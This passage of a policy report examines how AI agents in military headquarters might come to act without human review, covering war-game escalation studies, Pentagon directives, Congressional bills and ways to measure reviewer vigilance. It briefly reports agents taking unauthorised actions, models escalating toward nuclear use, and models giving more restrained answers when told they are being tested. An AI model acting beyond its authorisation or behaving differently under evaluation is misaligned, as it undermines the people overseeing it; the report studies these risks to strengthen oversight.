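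The study covered only Claude models and no military work. Because saving money was one of the goals, a lower safety score partly reflects a different trade-off between cost and safety, not just carelessness. But a headquarters could easily divide its work similarly, with one agent labelling targets, another choosing weapons and a third arranging ammunition. If it copied the remedy, it would have to let one agent change all the others' work, giving that agent more autonomy. A human officer could take that role instead, given enough time.

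Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that acts beyond it can also cause harm. Developers have reported that agents sometimes take actions their users haven't authorised. Software permissions can block an unauthorised action, but they can't make an agent look for problems outside its task.

### Escalation in simulated crises

An agent that drafts options for a commander can make force look more or less reasonable, even if it never gives an order. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, some of which had a deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. It lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. None of the models chose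 any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

A deadline in the game differs from the time pressure on a human reviewer because the model learned that the game would end at a certain turn, but had no less time to compute. The crises with deadlines also had different storylines from those without, so Payne couldn't fully isolate the deadline's effect, and Claude Sonnet 4 escalated about as far with a deadline as without one. Still, staff agents will often read about deadlines, such as in a report that a launcher will probably move in 25 minutes.

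Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put single multiple-choice questions to eight models. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, though it recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. In Payne's games, by contrast, each model used at least tactical nuclear weapons in more than 60 percent of the games it played. A game gives a model many chances to escalate, against an opponent that may be escalating too, so results from games are probably a better guide to a long crisis than to one request for advice.

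The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks an agent once won't see this variation, but a headquarters could have the software ask several times and show how much the answers vary. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether human experts would be more consistent.

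Tests may also make models look more restrained than they would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that told the models this was a test of alignment with human values lowered every model's average, and the overall average fell from about 21 to 7. The sentence also changed what influenced the answers most, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models to civilian casualties in 12.

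Chupilkin told the models they were being tested, so the experiment doesn't show that they would recognise a test on their own. But an armed force that announces a safety test in the prompt could approve an agent that gives more aggressive advice in a real headquarters than it gave in the test.

### Would delegation do less harm than tired officers?

Some officers see human planners as the weak point. Liikola and Blomvall (2025) write in *Beyond Linear Planning* that human decision-making is prone to bias and overload and may become a limiting factor if armed forces keep their present methods. They expect teams of agents to help adjust plans during combat if the agents are given enough authority. Their article is theoretical and reports no trial.

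Some evidence supports them. People left the Minab school listed as a military building in the database, and fewer than half of the human plans in the third DASH trial would have worked. An agent doesn't get tired, and as Ohlund said, "The computer does not forget." If an agent makes fewer serious mistakes than the officers it would replace, leaving the work to the officers could lead to more deaths.

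But this is mainly a reason to let agents write plans. Suppose that a tired officer working alone produces ten bad plans in every 100 and an agent produces three, so using the agent prevents seven. If the officer reviews the agent's plans, catches one of the three and spoils none of the good ones, only two bad plans remain. Letting the agent act alone is better only if the delay from review does more harm than that one bad plan, or if the officer wrongly rejects or changes too many good ones. The Air Force's published comparison gives no error rate for machine-made plans that people had reviewed, so it doesn't show whether letting the agent act alone is better.

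Wilcox and Metcalf object that war keeps producing situations unlike anything in a model's training data, where the model could fail badly and unpredictably. In the third DASH trial, the best tool did better than people on unfamiliar problems, which seems to count against this objection. But everyone in the trial received a briefing package with the commander's intent and data on the weapons. In a war, the important fact may be missing from the package, perhaps because the enemy has hidden it.

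Delegation could also be hard to reverse. Weist and Kepley acknowledge the worry that junior officers who hand their analysis to agents will lose the skill to do it themselves, and that a smooth brief may hide disagreements that a human staff would have argued over. They answer that people will keep checking the agents' work, but that answer fails if people stop checking because the agents have done well.

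Wilcox and Metcalf also have a moral objection, which better agents wouldn't remove. They believe that people who use violence should feel responsible for the result, because soldiers' lives depend on the staff's work. This is a serious reason to keep a person involved in choosing targets, but a much weaker reason to keep one involved in a routine fuel delivery.

The case for delegation is therefore strongest in work such as routine supply, where a staff can quickly measure results and correct mistakes. No published trial shows that agents are reliable enough to nominate targets or maintain the target database without review. If agents keep improving, commanders may well stop reviewing nominations before anyone has run the 3,000-package test that could justify doing so.

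## What do the rules require, and do they cover staff agents?

The Pentagon's main policy on machine autonomy, Directive 3000.09, will rarely prevent a commander from letting a staff agent work without review, because it regulates weapons and most staff agents aren't weapons. Other rules require designated people to make certain decisions, such as which intelligence an ally may see. In 2026 the Pentagon, the White House and both houses of Congress worked on changes that could affect how much a headquarters may delegate.

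### Where the weapons directive stops

The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

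Autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval unless an exemption applies, such as the one for local defence. Semi-autonomous weapons, which don't need this approval, may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control of the choice of target.

The directive covers only weapon systems, and it specifically excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities. These limits leave out most of the staff functions where commanders have the strongest reasons to delegate. An agent that redirects a surveillance drone is steering an unarmed platform, and the Army's planned network-defence agents would work in cyberspace. Software that orders ammunition or corrects the target database isn't a weapon system.

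Target nomination is a harder case. The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", which is close to what a nominating agent does. But the definition applies only within a weapon system, so it mostly doesn't cover software that proposes targets to an officer, who then chooses a weapon and orders the strike.

Suppose an agent finds a radar and sends its coordinates straight to a launcher that fires when it receives them. Together, the agent and the launcher select and engage a target, so they would probably count as an autonomous weapon and need senior approval. If a soldier at the launcher first has to confirm that the target is in range and press the button, the Pentagon could argue that an operator has selected the target and that the launcher is only semi-autonomous, even though the soldier knows only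 where the radar is supposed to be.

To guard against gradual changes to weapons, the directive also requires a new senior review when the armed forces substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets. Commanders need approval to modify a weapon so that it works outside the exemptions. No such requirement applies when an administrator changes a staff agent's permissions, or when the Pentagon replaces the language model in Maven.

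### What counts as appropriate human judgment?

The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard doesn't require constant human control, and the phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

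In practice, most of the required duties apply before anyone fires. Engineers must test the weapon against an enemy who adapts. Operators need training, controls they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get input from an operator.

That last requirement would be useful for staff agents too. An agent with a standing rule to share radar positions could stop and ask once the operation that justified the rule was over. But the directive doesn't say how much time a person must have, or how much they must know, before approving anything. Hawley found that air-defence developers read "positive human control" very loosely, and "appropriate levels" could be read just as loosely.

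The directive repeats five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 for all its AI. They require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and require that systems have well-defined uses and can be switched off. Their wording covers staff agents but doesn't identify any decision that a person must make.

### A doctrine in which AI starts the action

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides American staffs in choosing targets and planning strikes. It has not published the text, but Bloomberg described it on 25 June from internal documents, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI could initiate some steps while a person supervises, whereas under existing procedures a human initiates each action.

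On the five-step scale, that is a move from step 3 to step 4 or 5, depending on whether the person hears about the action in time to stop it. How much this matters depends on which actions the AI may start. Sending a drone for a second look is very different from adding a building to a strike list, and Amoussou's summary doesn't specify which kind of action the doctrine covers.

Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) adds that the speed of future war and rivals' success with AI may require American forces to use fully autonomous systems. If that summary is accurate, the Pentagon has accepted in principle that time pressure could justify delegation. But Sputnik is a Russian state outlet relaying someone else's report, so this detail needs to be confirmed in the document itself.

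A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision drew on several years of work and on lessons from operations. A defence official added that the Pentagon's AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets", nearly the same denial the department made about Agent Network. The denial is compatible with the doctrine because the denial describes present tools, while the doctrine's passage about AI starting actions describes possible future ones.

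### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum and ordered agencies to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon was already moving in this direction. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

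Trump also gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. There is no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. Outsiders can't tell whether a new version would cover staff agents.

The memorandum says AI systems must be "controllable", which means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". An agent at step 5 could meet that standard, which suggests that the administration might accept one. In the radar example, the officer reads that the drone has left the road and sends it back. The memorandum makes commanders responsible for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties and privacy, but it doesn't require a person to approve an agent's actions beforehand.

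The White House also ordered a governance policy for AI in all national security systems, with the same 90-day deadline. This policy may matter more for staff agents because it could cover planning and intelligence software whether or not that software counts as part of a weapon. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which may contain rules that the public won't see.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz once ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, and he co-wrote the aircraft-identification studies. He sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He welcomes the emphasis on a human chain of command but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

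This doubt is one reason to want a statute. Tsotniashvili, an analyst quoted by Small Wars Journal, says directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" by the executive branch without congressional approval. A statute is harder to change, though agencies still interpret it and Congress can write waivers into it.

### What would the House and Senate change?

Congress sets much of US defence policy in an annual bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House and Senate versions for 2027 would both extend rules written for weapons to some staff software.

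The House provision would make the Pentagon extend its autonomy policy to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the text specifically includes operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending engagements. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

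Maven and Agent Network would almost certainly be covered, but the word "intended" could leave out some of the 60,000 agents that Pentagon staff have built for themselves. For example, someone might build an agent to summarise cables, and a targeting cell might later rely on it without anyone having planned that.

The revised policy would have to cover human responsibility, audit trails, testing, training and means of intervention. It would also have to sort AI systems into categories with different limits. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds these requirements less prescriptive than the Senate's. The Pentagon would write the actual rules, so it could put most staff agents in a category with few limits.

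The Senate bill is stricter but covers less, since its main section applies to autonomous weapons and to military AI used in targeting. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that these systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. An investigator could then find out whether a false entry in a strike package came from an analyst, an old database or an agent that had merged two records.

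The Senate bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If an officer noticed in time that an agent had listed a clinic as a barracks, other headquarters could still learn from the mistake. The bill would require training in how to question or override an AI system, and would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The Senate bill's provision for human intervention suits weapons better than staff work. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". An officer can stop a drone on its way to a target. But if a staff agent made a wrong entry earlier, the officer has no reason to stop a strike that relies on it unless someone has noticed the error.

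The table applies the current directive and the two bills to things an agent might do without a person's approval. Pentagon lawyers might read some of the provisions differently.

| What the agent does | Current directive | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves an unarmed drone | Excluded | Perhaps, if it supports a strike | Perhaps, if it counts as targeting |
| Corrects the target database | Not covered | Covered, as target development | Probably covered |
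| Adds nominations to a strike list | Mostly not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sends ammunition to a battery | Not covered | Perhaps, as operational planning | Probably not covered |
| Blocks an intruder on a network | Excluded | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Sends targets to a launcher that fires automatically | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |

For staff agents, the strongest compromise would combine the House bill's scope with the Senate bill's provisions for records and a repository, but it would do little about time pressure. Just Security points out that the proposals don't settle how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, and don't address the pace of AI-enabled operations. A headquarters could probably comply with either bill while giving its officers three minutes to review each target package.

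Testing might also be a weak point. The Senate would give the Pentagon's operational test office much of the work of setting and checking standards, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to its version before sending it to the Senate.

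The bill has moved slowly since then. It was still before the armed services committees of both chambers on 6 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent them its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). No compromise text seems to be public yet, though Congress often finishes this bill in December or January.

### Can an AI company set the limits?

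A company that supplies a model can restrict its use by contract, including in staff work that no directive covers. But the Pentagon's response when Anthropic tried to keep two such restrictions shows that a supplier can be in a weak position.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to military systems, and signed a contract with OpenAI. Liang describes the Pentagon's actions against a prominent American technology firm as unprecedented.

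Both sides had a serious argument. A military can't base its plans on a tool that a company might withdraw during a war, and voters didn't elect Anthropic. But "lawful" is a weak limit where few laws apply, as is the case with staff agents. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails.

The White House later strengthened the government's position with NSPM-11, a memorandum that told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who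 decides what it may lawfully do. Nguyen wants Congress to set those limits.

A military with many models also depends less on any one company's usage policy, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis cites a report that Google agreed in April to classified work for "any lawful government purpose", with some restrictive language. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn statement in June that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war. If Anthropic objects to a use of Claude, an officer may be able to switch to another model.

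Even if Anthropic had won, its restriction on weapons would have done little to limit staff agents. The restriction covered fully autonomous weapons but allowed Claude to help an officer choose a target, and Claude was helping staffs through Maven while the company was defending the restriction. Anthropic's limit was roughly the same as the one in Directive 3000.09.

### What must the people who plan an attack do?

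The law of war applies to staff work more directly than the directive does. The main treaty rule, in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, covers "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is civilian, the attack must be cancelled or suspended. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

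These duties fall on people, so a planner may use an agent to compare satellite images but can't pass the duty to the agent. If an agent adds a building to a strike list without being asked, the officer who approves the strike and the commander who allowed the agent to add targets may both have to explain what they did to verify the target. Just Security warns that responsibility becomes harder to trace when bad data, software and poor supervision all contribute to a death.

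"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the law requires less checking from a crew with six seconds than from a staff with six days. The law doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a target. American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, a pace Airwars called "near unprecedented in modern conflict", and humanitarian groups worry that such a pace leaves too little time for precautions.

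A headquarters can't easily excuse a poor check of a target by pointing to a queue that its own software created. A longer review may not be feasible if a launcher is about to leave, but a building won't move, so a lack of time to check it is largely the result of the commander's own choices.

Some allied policies cover AI beyond weapons. The Cove contrasts the American standard with Britain's, which refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", and with NATO's principles for AI in defence, which require clear human responsibility. A British or NATO planning tool therefore falls under these policies even if it is not a weapon. But "context-appropriate" is about as vague as the American "appropriate levels", and a commander under pressure could use either phrase to justify a very short review.

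### Would wider rules slow useful tools?

The main objection to extending the directive is that almost anything in a headquarters can "materially influence" a decision about using force, even a weather forecast or a spreadsheet of fuel stocks. Spending just one hour reviewing each of the 60,000 agents on the Pentagon's portal would take 30 people about a year, and by then staff would have built thousands more.

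Some of the delayed tools would save lives. An automatic comparison of target lists with public maps might have flagged the school in Minab, but that tool would also influence decisions about using force and could wait months for approval. Task & Purpose quotes General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, as saying that his staff left a lot of intelligence unused because it had too few analysts. Votel supports using AI to help select targets. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in planning needs oversight by Congress, but he expected restrictions to be hard to loosen quickly enough as the tools improve.

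These are good arguments against putting every staff agent through the review for autonomous weapons, but neither bill would require that. Both allow rules to vary with risk. The Pentagon could exempt summaries and drafts but require a named official's approval before an agent is allowed to change a target list or remove a building's protection on its own. It could make that approval expire, and require a new one if the agent gets a new model or wider permissions.

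Such a rule would keep most of the time savings that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for in ammunition supply and air tasking, because in their proposals a person still reviews what the software prepares.

Clark gives another reason to regulate planning software. Human planning teams combine many kinds of expertise and check each other's work, whereas an AI system may weigh the same factors in ways no one can see. A commander who replaces the team with software removes those checks. Witnesses told Congress at the hearing Oliverio covered that human approval at the end may not make up for their loss.

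A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin suggests one way to loosen a rule as agents improve. It would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but let the defence secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. The Senate bill incorporated the ban but not the waiver. The Pentagon could use a similar comparison with trained people as its routine test for letting staff agents act alone, provided it tested them on realistic material.

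Maven's early record shows why test conditions matter. According to Just Security, its software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Newer models may do much better, but a headquarters that tested them only in clear weather wouldn't know whether it could trust them in snow.

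## What early signs would show the shift?

Agents would probably begin to act alone through small changes to software, rosters and procedures, each made for a sensible reason, without the headquarters announcing it. The signs below are in the order they would probably appear for a single task, such as nominating targets. The order is a judgement, and a headquarters might show the last sign in supply work but only the first in strikes.

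Programmers have already been through much of this shift with coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. In August, Anthropic replaced the permission requests with an automated check by default for individual and team subscribers. Many users had therefore stopped reviewing commands before Anthropic changed the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run about 20 percent of sessions without any approvals, and that experienced users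 gave it more freedom.

### Words and software change first

The earliest sign will probably be a change in how officials describe the human role, from "approve" to "monitor" or "supervise". A person who approves an action must do something before it happens, while a person who monitors or supervises it may only watch. Outsiders can look for this change in speeches, budgets, published doctrine and some contracts. The change may mean little, because officials use these words loosely. Britain's policy already referred to "appropriate human oversight" in November 2024, as The Cove notes. Formal doctrine may also lag behind practice, as it did with Phalanx, so the new wording can appear in speeches before it appears in manuals.

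Review steps may then merge, so that one officer's click replaces three. Vendors' demonstrations often show such mergers, because fewer clicks are a selling point. A merger can be harmless, since many old steps only moved data from one system to another. A headquarters can check this by counting how many items the old step sent back in its last six months. If it sent back none, little is lost by removing it, unless the reviewers had already stopped checking the items.

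The clearest technical sign is an agent gaining permission to write to the systems that task sensors, issue orders or store target lists. Contract requirements and product documents may mention write permission, but only the software's settings and logs show which agents have it. The permission may be harmless if the agent can write only to a drafts folder, or if a person must click to approve each entry before it takes effect. An inspector could count how often an agent's account made the last change before an entry took effect.

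### Then people check less

Once agents prepare most of the work, review times and override rates (the share of machine recommendations that reviewers reject or change) may fall. Both figures come from logs. They can also fall because the agent has improved, the cases have become easier or the screen now shows the evidence beside the summary.

Override rates also depend on what people are asked to approve. Claude Code's users approved 97 percent of its requests to run individual commands but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented. A headquarters that compared override rates for different kinds of item could mistake that difference for a change in how carefully people review. Logs of whether the reviewer opened any source behind the summary would help show how careful the review was, though a reviewer can open an image without examining it.

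The next signs are changes in staffing. A headquarters may assign fewer reviewers to more items, or have its lawyers check a sample of cases instead of every one. Rosters would show this directly, and budgets, job advertisements and testimony may provide indirect evidence. Fewer people may be enough if agents do the preparation and the remaining staff spend their time on judgement. Sampling is a respectable method that auditors rely on, but at the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, a lawyer who checked one in 20 would see 17 of them. A check made after a strike would be too late to stop it, though it could improve later ones.

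### Procedures catch up last

Batch approval lets an officer accept 40 items with one button. This is reasonable if the items amount to one decision, such as the loads on a single convoy, but more worrying if they are 40 buildings. Reviewers could check the logs to see whether officers ever remove one item from a batch before accepting the rest.

Under approval by silence, step 4 of the five-step scale, an action goes ahead unless someone objects within a time limit. A time limit is harmless if it cancels the action when nobody answers. An inspector would want to know what share of actions took effect without any human input, and whether anyone was at the desk to object.

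Standing authority for a whole class of actions goes further. It may be sound if the rule is narrow and expires, so the warning signs are repeated renewals and steady growth in the range of actions covered. The evidence would be in standing orders and unit procedures, which armed forces rarely publish. The Cove's article includes five draft procedures because formal doctrine did not yet include any. CSET recommends deploying AI tools to command centres during real operations so that staff can work out good practices there. This is sensible, but it means staff could follow a new habit for months before anyone writes it down.

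The last sign is that the review step disappears. That step may have duplicated another check, but if it didn't, outsiders might learn about its removal only from an accident investigation.

### From 12 minutes to 90 seconds

Suppose a targeting cell's median review time falls from 12 minutes to 90 seconds over a year, while its override rate falls from 8 percent to 0.5 percent. These changes could mean that the agents have become much better or that the reviewers have stopped reviewing, and the log alone can't establish which.

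To find out why reviewers rarely override the agents, the organisers secretly plant 50 packages with known serious errors among the real ones. If the reviewers catch 45, they are still checking well, and the low override rate probably reflects better agents. If they catch 20, the review has become largely a formality.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. The table is based on four assumptions: the cell handles 5,000 packages a day, its reviewers used to catch 80 percent of errors, planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and reviewers reject only bad packages.

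| | A year ago | Now, if reviewers catch 45 of 50 | Now, if reviewers catch 20 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Packages rejected per day | 400 | 25 | 25 |
| Estimated errors per day | 500 | 28 | 63 |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 3 | 38 |

Even in the last column, fewer errors get through than a year ago, so the agents must have improved as well. If the agents had not improved, 25 rejections a day would mean that reviewers were catching only 5 percent of errors, which would be two or three of the 50 planted ones.

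Weak review becomes dangerous if the agents get worse again, perhaps because the headquarters has changed models or the enemy has changed its decoys. If errors returned to 500 a day, reviewers who catch 90 percent would miss 50, and reviewers who catch 40 percent would miss 300. The override rate would rise in both cases, but nobody could tell from it how many errors reviewers were still missing.

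Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish 45 caught from 20 caught. With 45 caught, the true catch rate is probably between 79 and 96 percent, and with 20 caught it is probably between 28 and 54 percent. Ten errors would be too few, because the ranges for nine caught and four caught overlap. To reliably detect a smaller change, such as a fall from 90 to 80 percent, the organisers would need about 200 planted errors before the change and another 200 after it.

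A headquarters that gets a bad score still has to decide what to do next. Anthropic ran a similar test on 1,053 paid testers by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the check missed. The share they stopped fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

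Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. A commander with similar results could do the same, or could give reviewers more time and fewer items. The results may not carry over to targeting, where the text of a target package can look harmless even though the building is a clinic. The testers also had less at stake than an officer would, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic has a financial interest in the results because it sells the product, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

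### Test images in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors for decades. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the object was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low.

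*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 test images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The paper recommends at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. As average scores rose towards 90 percent and beyond, the images became less effective at separating good screeners from mediocre ones, and by the last six months it took 189 images to reach 0.7.

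Fifty planted errors are enough to test a targeting cell but not its individual officers, because each of ten reviewers would see only five. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough. The airport in that study added test images to 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, an officer who reviews 50 packages a shift would need about 69 shifts to see 100 planted errors.

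The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on the test images also did better in these tests, but they caught a smaller share of the real items, 79 percent on average. Buser and colleagues think some test images are unrealistically easy. A headquarters would face the same problem if its planted errors were crude, such as a target in the sea. It could create more realistic ones by copying past mistakes, including outdated records and summaries that omit an inconvenient report.

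Planting errors may also make reviewers more careful, because it gives them something to find. If a headquarters plants errors only during an inspection, its reviewers may look more careful than they are for the rest of the year. The organisers also need to count the good packages that reviewers reject, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted errors. The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms properly, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

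In airport screening, a missed test image is harmless because the bag never contained the gun, but a false target missed at a headquarters could reach an aircraft. To prevent that, someone outside the cell would need a list of the planted packages, and the software would have to block them after the review. The organisers would also have to keep the planted packages out of the shared target database, where other agents might act on them.

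### Scorecard to December 2026

The scores below concern American headquarters, which have the fullest public record. "Seen" means public evidence shows the sign, and "partly seen" means it shows a weaker form of the sign or a plan for it. "Not seen" means no public source reports the sign, which is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. "Unknowable from outside" means only logs or inspectors could show it.

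| Sign | Who could observe it | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approve" becomes "supervise" in speeches and doctrine | Outsiders | Seen | Officials' statements since 2024; press accounts of the April doctrine |
| The same change in contracts and budgets | Outsiders, in part | Not seen | Maven has stable funding, but no known text drops approval |
| Review steps merge | Outsiders, in part | Partly seen | Maven has merged handovers, but not provably formal approvals |
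| Agents can write to tasking, order or target systems | Inspectors | Partly seen | Maven sends fire orders and releases intelligence automatically, at least after approval |
| Review times fall | Inspectors with logs | Unknowable from outside | No published figures |
| Override rates fall | Inspectors with logs | Unknowable from outside | No published figures |
| Fewer people review more items | Outsiders, in part | Partly seen | The 20-person exercises; cuts to civilian-protection staff |
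| Lawyers move to spot checks | Inspectors with rosters | Not seen | Officials say lawyers still review targets |
| Approval in batches | Inspectors with logs | Unknowable from outside | No published procedures |
| Approval by silence | Inspectors; outsiders if a vendor shows it | Not seen | No known staff tool has a countdown |
| Standing authority for classes of action | Inspectors; outsiders, in part | Partly seen | Warnings to aircrews within seconds; Maven's disclosure tool |
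| A review step disappears | Inspectors | Not seen | The Army in Europe plans full automation of some targeting work |

Evidence of a change in wording predates the new doctrine. In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said of keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore." At the same event Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Pentagon now describes Agent Network's agents as "human-supervised", according to Perez, although the Pentagon also promises in its press release that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

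Other wording is harder to classify. Leaders quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* described the goal as "human decisions at machine speed". That goal leaves the decision to a person but sets a pace at which a person can hardly make one. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that Hegseth's January memo apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment over autonomous weapons. That probably goes too far, since the memo didn't repeal the directive that sets the requirement, but leaving the requirement out is a sign of what the Pentagon's leaders wanted to emphasise.

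The newest evidence concerns how the Pentagon classifies information. Traditionally, only specially designated officials have made original classification decisions, which set how secret a new kind of information is. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of an AI-backed Air Force system for this work. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all such decisions.

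The phrase could describe a library of officials' past decisions, which would be useful and fairly harmless, or software that makes such decisions. The Air Force has good reason to want help, since it describes high error rates and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. In its request to industry, it also called the present "human-intensive" process incompatible with the volume and speed of information, which is an argument from time pressure even though the work isn't combat. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that most of the information probably isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much, but that AI could spread wrong labels faster.

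There is even less evidence about legal work. Defense One reported that Cameron Stanley has said the Pentagon is exploring pilot projects that use AI for legal advice and contracts, with humans still in the process. These projects aren't a move to spot checks, and the contract work, at least, has little to do with strikes.

Write permission would probably deserve a firmer score if more information were public. Published counts of the agents on GenAI.mil range from Stanley's "over 60,000" to the "hundreds of thousands" in a Pentagon statement relayed by Fudan University. None separates agents that only read and draft from agents that can change another system.

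Congress could fill some of these gaps. The Senate bill would require target-selection records and a repository of failures, both of which would help inspectors. Liang reports that another section would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. That assessment would help interpret the staffing signs, because a small team of reviewers is enough only if its members can still do the analysis themselves.

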